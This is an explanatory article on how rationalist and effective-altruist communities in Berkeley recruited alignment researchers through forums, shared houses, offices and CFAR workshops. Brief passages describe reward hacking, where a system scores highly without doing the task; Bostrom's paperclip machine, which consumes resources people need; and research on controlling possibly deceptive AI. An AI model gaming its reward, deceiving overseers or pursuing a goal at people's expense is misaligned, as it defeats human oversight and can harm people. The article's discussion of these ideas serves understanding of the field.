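# How Bay Area rationalist and effective-altruist networks recruited alignment researchers and shaped their assumptions

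## The rationalist and effective-altruist communities of the Bay Area

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Many alignment researchers came to the field through two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. These communities ran a small set of houses, workshops, conferences and fellowships, and Berkeley, California, was one of their centres. The rationalist community grew from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Its members want to reason better, and they began to worry about AI early. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many of them consider AI risk the top priority.

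The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* became standard reading for newcomers, described a thought experiment that illustrates what alignment researchers fear. Someone gives a very capable machine one harmless goal, making paperclips. Making more paperclips takes more material, and the goal gives the machine no reason to spare the material that people need to live. *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink retells the story and stresses that the machine is indifferent to people and never turns evil.

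That outcome would be the clearest case of an existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of this definition is contentious. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and now criticises them, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that "lost prospects" usually means the loss of one particular high-technology utopia, so humanity carrying on much as it is could count as a catastrophe. Torres also grants that many people at the AI companies reject that vision or have never noticed it. The definition is therefore a poor guide to what any one researcher wants.

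Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and government standards, and treats alignment as its technical core. Everyday usage is looser, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents a habit of defining the entire field by catastrophic harms from future systems. Navaie also notes that researchers work from sparse and indirect evidence, because nobody can test a system to failure when failure might end civilisation. This bears on how beliefs spread in the field, since newcomers cannot check past estimates of extinction risk against outcomes and have to rely on the arguments and the people who make them.

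### Two beginnings

The rationalists' worry about AI is older than their community. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, but did not start LessWrong until February 2009, as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog he had been writing for. The forum took its vocabulary from his long series of essays, the Sequences. In them he teaches readers to hold beliefs in degrees, to revise them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in, and to watch for the systematic errors that psychologists call cognitive biases.

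The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught the same lessons in person, and its origin ties them closely to AI. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a 2016 New York Times article on how it began. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a solution, and CFAR took its present name the following year. At least some of the people who designed the lessons therefore had a conclusion in mind that they hoped clear thinkers would reach. That doesn't make the training a pretext, since someone who believes that most people misjudge a real danger will naturally expect better judgement to reveal it.

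LessWrong attracts a particular sort of person and then screens new arrivals. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the forum discusses AI, reports survey figures showing that 56.5% of members are in computing and 67.1% are atheists. Moderators read every first contribution before it appears, and readers vote posts up or down. Salamon recalls a broader group in earlier years. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), she writes that the people who commented on Overcoming Bias and went to its meetups between 2007 and 2011 were deeply engaged but, unlike the later rationalists, did not form a school of thought. This is one insider's impression, but it carries some weight because the comparison counts against the later period, which she helped to lead and had little reason to criticize.

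Effective altruism began at Oxford, among philosophers who asked how to give well. William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 as an umbrella for two existing projects: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The movement draws on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and especially on the work of the philosopher Peter Singer. Its early recommendations included deworming medicine for Kenyan children, which looked like a better use of money than education spending because sick children learn little even in a good school.

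With one more premise, the same arithmetic leads to AI. If people who will live centuries from now count as much as people alive today, and there could be enormous numbers of them, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any good a donor could do this year. This position is called longtermism. A reader who doubts that anyone can predictably affect the far future, or who gives less weight to people not yet born, can accept the deworming argument without accepting this one.

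Observers disagree about whether effective altruists took up AI late or were concerned with it from the start. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes a movement that began by trying to reform philanthropy and gradually turned to threats to humanity's long-term survival. The researcher Mollie Gleiberman distinguishes a public effective altruism, with causes that outsiders accept easily, such as animal welfare, from a core more concerned with AI. She argues that the public side helps recruit people into the core. The projects the Centre housed in 2012 fit Frazier's order of events better, but we can't tell from them what the founders already thought about AI in private.

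### How the two communities came to overlap

Rationalists still start by asking whether a belief is true and how anyone would know, while effective altruists start by asking where the next dollar or working year would do the most good. For effective altruists, AI is one possible cause among several, including global poverty, farm animals and pandemics. The rationalists had a forum and a small institute in Berkeley, and the effective altruists had a charity, a careers service and academic philosophers in Oxford.

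A common moral outlook and an interest in AI helped draw the two communities together. Of the LessWrong members surveyed, 63.9% accepted consequentialism, the family of ethical views, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky in the Bay Area. In 2016 a paper by machine-learning researchers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophical worry into technical problems that engineers could start working on. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

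People and money also moved between the two places. The largest effective-altruist conference of 2015 took place in Mountain View, south of San Francisco, and its speakers included MacAskill, Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Salamon recalls that effective altruists provided a good part of CFAR's workshop income before 2020, because they had heard the workshops would make them better at effective altruism.

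Six organisations recur in this history.

| Organisation | What it is |
|---|---|
| MIRI | Research institute in Berkeley, dating from 2000; the oldest organisation devoted to alignment |
| LessWrong | The rationalists' main online forum, open since 2009 |
| CFAR | Non-profit in Berkeley that grew out of MIRI and has run residential workshops on reasoning since 2012, with a long break after early 2020 |
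| Centre for Effective Altruism | Oxford charity that builds and supports the effective-altruist community |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers service whose job board and advice point people towards work on AI risk, among other causes |
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation with the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025; the largest funder of the recruitment channels |

The same circles also drew people into building advanced AI. Torres told Hendrix that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, had a long history in this milieu before they started it, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with drawing him and many others into the pursuit of human-level AI. If so, warnings about the technology also led people to build it. Torres also claims that almost nobody would be discussing such AI today without these ideologies. That is much harder to support,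 because we can't observe how computing would have developed without them.

### Twenty people in 2008

Salamon writes that in 2008, when she joined the field, perhaps twenty people worked on existential risk from AI, doing the equivalent of perhaps five full-time jobs between them. These are round numbers, recalled seventeen years later, and she doesn't list names. Even if the true numbers were two or three times higher, the field would have had at most about sixty people.

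A field of that size has hardly any jobs to advertise and no degree that leads to it. Salamon says that when she arrived, Michael Vassar, another early member of the scene, taught her and many others about rationality, and that she also learned from Yudkowsky. She remembers working extremely hard while feeling cut off from almost everyone she knew, because the danger did not register with them, and strongly trusting the few others who shared the work. She says she later built up CFAR partly so that people working on AI risk would feel less alienated. Recruitment therefore had a social side from the start, and on her account it met a need that had little to do with winning arguments. It also meant that anyone who joined during those years had probably met, or at least corresponded with, someone already in the field.

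The field's small size was another reason to recruit. 80,000 Hours compares causes by three measures: how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress extra effort would bring) and how neglected it is. By Salamon's figures, one full-time recruit in 2008 would have increased the total work in the field worldwide by a fifth. Few other causes could offer a talented graduate such a large effect, and persuading two friends to join would have counted for more than most research one person could do alone.

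McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 were in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy. This implies roughly two-hundredfold growth since 2008, but that figure is only a rough guide because his definitions are surely wider than Salamon's. Much of the expansion took place outside the usual academic routes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's drawbacks but may lack some of its strengths.

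### AI safety as an epistemic culture

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, is the fullest outside study of how this ecosystem sustains itself. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began the study at Princeton University. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and arrangements by which a group produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. The term comes from the anthropologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared particle physicists with molecular biologists in the 1990s and found that they differed in their tools, their styles of reasoning and how they related theory to observation. Researchers can study an epistemic culture by looking at what its members do all day, without judging whether the members' conclusions are correct.

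During her doctorate at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed the group at AI events, where they formed a tight cluster somewhat apart from the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later disgraced, began to fund the field through his FTX Future Fund, which prompted the study. The team started with the fund and the 80,000 Hours website, then examined how the community built itself up and made its claims. In a companion project, they studied the daily work of people in alignment.

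Their main contention is that the overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. A summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre, lists the four channels that they analysed:

1. online community-building, through web forums and career advice;
2. forecasting, which supplies estimates of what AI will do and when;
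3. AI safety research;
4. prize competitions.

The paper argues that these reinforce one another. It opens with an imagined computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and ends up at a company building language models, still reading research from the forums in the evenings. At each step the student is both learning about a subject and joining a group. Ahmed told Overthink that researchers posted much of their work on the forums without peer review and built on one another's posts very quickly. Recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy, and they read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord.

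Ahmed writes as a critic, and the paper appeared in a special issue on ideology and power in AI. One of the issue's editors, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the collected papers too negative about the community or too ready to generalise. Even readers who reject the critique can verify the list of channels, because the forums and prize announcements are public. The claim that these channels form a single community is more open to dispute. Frazier considers the boundaries too fluid for a precise definition and points to members from many countries and professions. Ahmed found many of her interviewees earnest, and some neither called themselves effective altruists nor believed in longtermism.

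She also reports anecdotally that she kept meeting people in effective-altruist T-shirts and similar items who told her that they did not agree with all the ideas and simply liked the community. They belonged to it without first accepting all its beliefs. She does not report whether their beliefs later moved towards those of their friends, and her study was not designed to measure this.

All four of her channels can also work online, but much of the recruiting that people in the field remember took place in person, in Berkeley living rooms and at week-long retreats. How did those settings turn a curious visitor into an alignment researcher? Did coming in that way shape researchers' assumptions that the risk of catastrophe is high, that advanced AI is near, and that the main danger is a single misaligned agent? The people who accepted the invitation may instead have already leaned towards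 those views.

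## Shared houses, shared offices and friendships

Living and working close together recruits people in small steps. A newcomer goes to a party or meetup, then finds a room in a shared house or a desk in a shared office. Over lunch they meet people who run research groups and hear about unadvertised work. When a job opens, someone who knows them can vouch for them. Nobody has to set out to recruit, and the newcomer may feel that they were just making friends. This sequence is a composite of evidence from different people and places.

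The first step is easy to document because many events are open to anyone. Many rationalists read Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Its post *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday* announced an evening event at a Berkeley venue in June 2026. Guests did not have to register, pay or know anything about the blog, and Alexander urged people to come even if they feared that nobody would like them.

That October a community organiser, Dony Christie, held a picnic in a San Francisco park that he chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. About two dozen people came, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). A researcher who sees safety as an engineering problem shared a blanket with a protest organiser who wants all advanced AI development to stop. They sat beside Matthew Khoriaty, who had recently turned down nearly $200,000 a year at Amazon for an AI safety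 fellowship at a third of the pay. He made that choice before the picnic, so his case isn't evidence that such gatherings change minds. But a student sitting next to him could have learned about the fellowship and met someone who had accepted the pay cut.

A room in a shared house or a desk in a shared office is harder to get than an invitation because somebody has to approve the newcomer, so personal connections matter from this point on.

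### A house on Delano Avenue

In 2013 the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei moved into a house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela and led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Báo Mới's *Cặp anh em xây đế chế Anthropic bằng văn hóa 'khác thường'*, a Vietnamese summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, describes the house as a meeting place for people interested in science, technology and social causes. More than half of the seven founders of Anthropic, the AI company that the Amodeis co-founded in 2021, lived there at some point.

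Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* gives the address as Delano Avenue and draws on interviews with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to their leaders. Dario was working on AI at Google, and Daniela was at the payments company Stripe, where she had befriended Greg Brockman. When Brockman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he tried and failed to recruit Dario and another housemate for the founding team. He became a regular visitor to the house, and Karnofsky got him interested in some of effective altruism's ideas. By mid-2016 Dario had joined OpenAI, impressed by the people it had hired. Brockman later recruited Daniela too.

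Friendship let Brockman approach Dario and try again after Dario refused the first offer. But friendship alone did not persuade Dario, who accepted only once OpenAI had a strong team, which a stranger could also have judged. Daniela's case is closer to the usual picture of hiring through friends.

Early in 2016, Brockman, Dario and Karnofsky argued in the house about how to build AI. Brockman thought that if the technology would change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. The other two doubted it was wise to broadcast the most dramatic expectations, and Dario preferred to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know, and years later he saw the exchange as an early sign of what would divide OpenAI from Anthropic. The story comes from people who have spent years on opposite sides of a feud, so the division may look sharper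 now than it did at the time.

All three men assumed that AI might transform everyone's life, but they disagreed about what to do next. The siblings, at least, seem to have formed their broader outlook before the house. According to Báo Mới, their interest in effective altruism came from late-night talks about how to do good, held when Dario was home from Princeton. The account shows the house's company changing the views of only one of the three, Brockman. His visits increased his interest in effective altruism, a philosophy of giving, but he had already founded an AI laboratory by then.

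### What Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (March 2017) sets out the reasons for giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other board member. The two-sentence "Relationship disclosures" section states that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, "live in the same house as Holden", and that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

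Amodei and Christiano's advisory role matters more than the shared address. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI research company, and it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Amodei and Christiano were two of those advisers, and both worked for OpenAI. The foundation did not say which advisers it had relied on for this judgement, or whether the two men had recused themselves. It also consulted other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories.

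When it made its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy expected the two organisations to communicate productively, partly because both were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for more alignment research. The foundation hoped to connect OpenAI with groups worried about AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded.

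The foundation also gave reasons unrelated to friendship. OpenAI had first approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. The foundation reasoned that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within twenty years, a leading developer would probably have far more influence than any group devoted only to reducing risk. A funder who had never met the Amodeis could have reached the same decision by that argument. We can't know what the foundation would have decided without the shared house, so the disclosure establishes a conflict of interest but not that it changed the result.

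Some of the criticism of the grant at the time had little to do with the living arrangements. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman called the grant the foundation's largest ever and said it bought a board seat. He suspected that OpenAI's work had little bearing on superintelligence and feared that it would draw money and attention away from groups that did study the problem, such as MIRI. Naik's *Open Philanthropy Project* records that Open Philanthropy had changed its policy on relationship disclosures by the end of August 2017, though the timing alone does not show that the change was connected to this grant.

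According to Mint, Daniela joined OpenAI the year after she married Karnofsky, who was on its board. A major donor had nominated him to that seat, and for a time both his wife and his brother-in-law, who became research director, were on the staff.

### The Lightcone offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, offered this kind of closeness to many more people. In August 2021 it opened offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationalist projects, and it closed them in March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran the offices, explained why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a frank account of how they worked.

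Between 500 and 600 people used the offices, counting guests and partygoers, and about a hundred had more or less permanent access. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. That is roughly $1,100 a month for each of those hundred people, excluding staff salaries. Lightcone's income in those years came mostly from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with a good deal from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund in 2022, according to a reply from Lightcone in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*

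FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices in Lightcone's shared office space. Trainees from SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, came for two and a half months at a time, so they could get to know possible employers over lunch. Lightcone published figures on visitors, but not on how many of them found work this way.

Pace wrote that the team invited people whose work on existential risk it respected, along with people in good standing in the wider community and their colleagues. Good standing meant, for example, widely read research or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. The team kept out people who had broken important norms, by lying or committing sexual assault, and people whom many others would find repellent or frightening to work beside. Over the last year, Pace wrote, he had chosen people mainly for their good standing, and so had let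 in more and more people whose motives and thinking he doubted. A grant from a big funder thus helped a person get a desk near further sources of work.

Habryka's main reason for closing the offices was that he had lost trust in the community they served. His doubts began before FTX collapsed in late 2022, and the collapse deepened them. Like Torres, he thought these circles had helped create the leading AI companies, and he would have preferred that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed. By helping everyone in the network, the offices also contributed to that outcome.

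Pace's complaint was more practical. He said that people in the offices did little to invest in one another, and he saw few new projects start there except between people who already had a long history together. He had hoped for the opposite, so his account is good evidence that sharing a building is not enough to make people collaborate. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because people can hear about jobs over lunch without starting projects together.

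### Constellation and Lighthaven in 2026

Two other places in Berkeley now do much of what the offices did. Constellation is a non-profit that runs fellowships and a shared workspace in an office building. Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting from autumn 2026, describes it as a meeting place and the physical hub of the AI safety community. Antena 3's *Clădirea de birouri unde „pesimiștii AI” se adună pentru a prezice Apocalipsa* quotes researchers from three groups in the same block: Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive; METR, which tests the abilities of leading models; and the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts.

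Lighthaven is Lightcone's venue, a former hotel called the Rose Garden Inn. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, lent about $16.5 million to buy it. When a reader asked how Lighthaven differed from the offices Lightcone had closed, Lightcone's staff first said that it charges for most things, which made relations with users less "weird and sycophantic". It mainly hosts programmes and events, and only ten to twenty people work there permanently, including Lightcone's team. The staff also called it more selective than the offices and less insular, because large events bring in people from neighbouring communities.

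Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events at Lighthaven in the previous year, with thousands of attendees. The page shows $1,457,155 raised towards a $2 million goal. Lightcone had told donors that it expected to shut down and begin selling the venue if it raised less than $1.4 million, so one of the network's best-known meeting places narrowly survived.

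Mox, a similar workspace in San Francisco, hosts meetups and AI safety work and was also raising money in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*.

Lighthaven is open to visitors, but not all of them find it ordinary. In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) describes going there one Monday after her other plans fell through. She and a friend call such outings "anthropology", their code for doing something disturbing. She saw people having a very good time in a world they had built for themselves. A visitor who already shares their worries could feel at home in the same crowd, and would be more likely to come back.

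### Vetting, trust and a place for unusual people

Vetting applicants takes less time when the recruiter already knows them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers from scratch, while with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". The difference is greater in a young field, where few applicants have a long record. An acquaintance has seen how the applicant thinks, perhaps over months.

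Trust also lets people share unfinished results across organisations. Transformer says these personal ties make possible the close collaboration that the field needs, and finds them unsurprising given how small the field was. Academics also marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples face in finding jobs at the same university.

Friends outside a company can also help an employee who wants to leave it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about human extinction. By his account, he decided alone and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports this, along with his critics' view that it was a coordinated campaign for regulation. Coxon had spent his early adulthood among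 rationalists in London and was not a major figure in the San Francisco circle that took up his cause.

The network has also supported people whom outsiders thought odd. For years most academics dismissed worries about existential risk from AI as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A house or office where everyone took the subject seriously was a practical help to researchers who met that reaction at work, much as Salamon remembers of the field's early days.

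Habryka wrote that he had felt strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the Lightcone offices, and that giving in was probably "a terrible mistake". As a result, an office for people with unusual ideas had begun to favor those who were socially at ease, a trait that has little to do with being right about AI.

### Conflicts of interest and hiring by acquaintance

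The same ties make independence hard to demonstrate. According to Transformer, almost any Bay Area safety researcher has close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. One of its examples is METR, which tests the companies' models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from those companies, and it has also hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

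These facts aren't evidence of a bad decision, but they mean that an outsider who wants to know whether a test was strict or a grant was deserved has few people to ask who aren't friends with someone involved. The people the outlet interviewed generally thought that people handled these tensions in good faith, but friends would be likely to think that of each other.

Transformer acknowledges in the article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. This gives the outlet a reason to go easy on the foundation, which makes its list of the foundation's marriages and hires more credible but its reassurance about good faith less so.

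Altair's shortcut puts people outside the circle at a disadvantage. If an employer can skip most of the vetting for a friend of a friend, a stranger needs to be noticeably better to get the same job. People who cannot afford to move to Berkeley, or who dislike parties, have a harder time getting into the circle. Personal trust also matters online. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough by itself. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish through the usual machine-learning conferences and journals, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

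The drawbacks affect insiders too. Habryka, who had founded one of the central offices, wrote that the arrival of Lightcone's and Constellation's workspaces, along with more money and status, had made the inner circle more important, and that he worried about being left out of it himself. Many researchers told him they found it hard to think clearly in that setting and thought better away from Berkeley. He admitted he did not know whether their work had improved. Their reports are still some evidence, since they were describing pressure on their own thinking and had little to gain by admitting it.

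People behave differently at parties and shared lunches when everyone knows these can lead to a job. One person in the Lightcone offices told Pace they often could not tell whether a newcomer was curious about research or was working out how the community handed out rewards, because the questions sounded the same. Pace also remembered someone who joined the offices while looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted to find, this person admitted knowing little about him and said a colleague often used the phrase.

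Pace concluded that long stays were a poor way to choose people. For the SERI MATS trainees, he would have preferred a four-day workshop where the organisers could think alongside many candidates and then invest in a few. His model was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of free workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran until early 2020 and that also served as job interviews.

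## Workshops: CFAR and AI Risk for Computer Scientists

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) grew out of the general reasoning workshops that CFAR had been running since 2012. Both programmes brought a small group of strangers to a house for several days of classes, with conversation in the evenings. Most participants in the general workshops paid to learn to think more clearly, whereas MIRI paid for AIRCS because it wanted to hire people.

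### Four and a half days in a shared house

A CFAR workshop runs from Wednesday evening until late Sunday. On CFAR's current published schedule, breakfast is at eight and activities continue until about nine at night, with many breaks and a long lunch. Guests generally share bedrooms. Half the guests are between 22 and 30. The early workshops had about 25 guests. According to *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (2025), CFAR raised the number to 40 once it had settled what to teach, and has since gone back to 25, with about a dozen staff and volunteers. Most classes have around eight guests.

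From 2012 to 2020, a place at a CFAR workshop cost $3,900, including food and lodging, and CFAR offered refunds to participants who decided afterwards that it hadn't been worth the money. Aspiring effective altruists could often get a large discount if they needed one, according to *CFAR Workshop in Hindsight*, a participant's account of a workshop near Prague.

CFAR took some techniques directly from academic papers, adapted others from outside practices and invented the rest. Trigger-action plans, for example, come from psychology. A person chooses an event they are bound to notice, such as sitting down at their desk, and ties a small action to it, such as asking what matters most that day.

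The "inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the intuitive part of the mind that predicts what will happen next. Suppose a student says she will finish a thesis chapter by Friday. She pictures Friday evening with the chapter unfinished and notices whether the picture surprises her. If it doesn't, part of her never believed the plan. She can then imagine what kept her from finishing and deal with that first.

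Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. Suppose one friend thinks the student should leave her doctorate to work on AI risk, and another thinks she should stay. The first would change their mind if research groups refused to hire people without doctorates, and the second would if the groups hired such people readily. Their shared crux is whether the groups hire people without doctorates, so they can check whom the groups have hired instead of arguing about careers in general. CFAR's *May Newsletter* describes a weekend when a dozen experienced volunteers practised this by generating disagreements, searching for cruxes, paraphrasing each other and turning vague claims into ones they could check.

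Neither method favours any view about AI. A sceptic could use double crux to talk a friend out of worrying about it. But the workshops encouraged people to reconsider large decisions. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR for much of this time and leads it again, writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that guests became able, at least briefly, to consider changing things they had taken for granted, including their careers. They did this thinking in a house where some of the most admired people believed that AI might kill everyone.

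Salamon chose the retreat format for its social effects. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), she argues that much of human thinking is social, and that people let themselves think in a certain way when they are around others who think that way and seem healthy and happy. Guests need about two days to settle in among strangers, which leaves two and a half days for unusually earnest conversation. She found that a week achieved little more, because people got tired. Her theory applies to false beliefs as well as true ones, so it would also explain how a group could pass on a mistake.

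CFAR has not tested most of its techniques in randomised trials, and it is uncertain how much the techniques themselves help. One guest at a free workshop in Prague in 2022 liked the event but thought the techniques resembled ordinary time-management advice mixed with group coaching. The guest suspected that some of the workshops' effect came from the atmosphere of commitment, the kind of people who apply and, at the paid workshops, the size of the fee.

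### The alumni

CFAR ran about sixty events of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020. Salamon puts total attendance at about 1,900, counting repeat attendees each time they came. CFAR reports more than 1,000 alumni on its website.

Alumni had a mailing list and reunions, one of which drew about 80 people, including partners and friends, to the mountains of the Czech Republic. Many guests told Salamon that a workshop was the first place they had made friends since college, ten or more years earlier. The staff deliberately encouraged friendships by giving guests work to do in pairs and flashcards for learning everyone's names and faces, because they thought real friendship and changing one's mind went together. Salamon said that people came to the classes, became absorbed in something and in some cases moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI. Others helped found the Future of Life Institute,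 a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI.

A supporter writing in 2016 gave CFAR some of the credit for an early success in the field, a conference where the Future of Life Institute brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers. Musk then pledged $10 million for AI safety. According to the supporter, the institute's leaders had attended CFAR workshops, and CFAR had inspired many of the volunteers who helped it hold the conference. The supporter may well be right about who was involved, but it is harder to know whether the same people would have found each other without CFAR.

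The workshops could also send people in the opposite direction. Another former guest recalled in 2025 that CFAR had finally got them to study properly how to contribute to AI capabilities (making the systems more powerful), which they now think was a bad result. CFAR had helped them act on a plan that most of its staff would have regretted.

### The decision of December 2016

On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety. According to *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), the staff believed that poor thinking, by individuals and groups, held AI safety back more than a shortage of professed supporters did. They therefore planned to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups tackling existential risk. They had in mind students and researchers in machine learning, effective altruists choosing careers, and people fascinated by how thinking works. CFAR would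 continue its general workshops, partly because it needed the revenue.

The announcement worried some of CFAR's supporters. One attendee of that May's workshop had been willing to come partly because CFAR was, or at least seemed, separate from MIRI. Another reader expected attendees to face more pressure to accept the community's view of AI without working it out for themselves.

Some people who shared CFAR's concern about AI objected for tactical reasons. They thought an organisation with no declared cause could recruit a wider range of people, including some who would be put off by an open focus on AI. One commenter summed up CFAR's part in drawing people to the Bay Area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk).

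Salamon replied nine days after the announcement, in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). She promised that CFAR would give guests all the information they would want, even if staff thought it might lead them to the wrong conclusion. She also said that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if guests knew how it worked. If followed, that rule would prevent CFAR from using an appearance of neutrality to attract people.

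Salamon also admitted a mistake. CFAR had begun from a worry about AI, but two of her closest colleagues, Michael Smith, known as Valentine, and Julia Galef, had joined in 2012 intending to build a rationality organisation with no favoured cause. Salamon thought she had treated them badly on this point. She blamed poor planning and denied any scheme.

The most developed objection came from a lawyer who had attended one of the first training camps in 2011 and now worked on homelessness. He said he would probably stop his modest yearly donations. He argued that if the staff worked almost entirely with people who put AI first, and socialised with the same people, they would be strongly tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported that priority. He added that events would do little to correct them, because a layperson can't check the success of work on AI risk the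 way they can check the average global temperature.

A defender of the change answered that people can rely on one another when making plans if they know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety. This helps a team with a settled goal, but it doesn't address the lawyer's worry about how the team would find out that the goal was mistaken.

### How far CFAR was a funnel into MIRI

In October 2021 an online commenter guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and 40% something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was.

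According to a former colleague's more detailed history, most of CFAR's effort and teaching from 2015 to 2018 had nothing to do with supplying MIRI with staff. But CFAR ran some programmes for that purpose, including the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a residential summer course for people who might do MIRI's kind of research. The staff also looked for promising people at the ordinary workshops. Between 2018 and 2020, AIRCS grew from a side project that borrowed CFAR's logistics into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

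The two accounts agree on most of the facts but disagree about what to count. A guest at an ordinary workshop in 2015 could have sat through four days of classes on reasoning with little about AI in them. But Salamon now writes that a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or to a lesser extent for other safety groups, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way.

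Instructors also had different reasons for working at CFAR. Leah, who taught there for a year in its early period, told people that her job was teaching defensive driving for the brain. She knew that some colleagues were there because they thought it was the best thing they could do about existential risk, but that wasn't her own reason. She describes the old approach, in its crudest form, as putting thoughtful, driven people into a workshop and getting "x-risk-pilled possible researchers" out.

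### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

In September 2016, CFAR used a grant from the Future of Life Institute to run a forerunner of AIRCS for people in machine learning. It combined most of a standard CFAR workshop with a day on alignment. The regular series ran from February 2018 to early 2020. CFAR and MIRI held about nine workshops a year and kept each to about fifteen guests so that staff could have more one-to-one conversations. At that rate, the series would have had room for roughly 270 guests in total.

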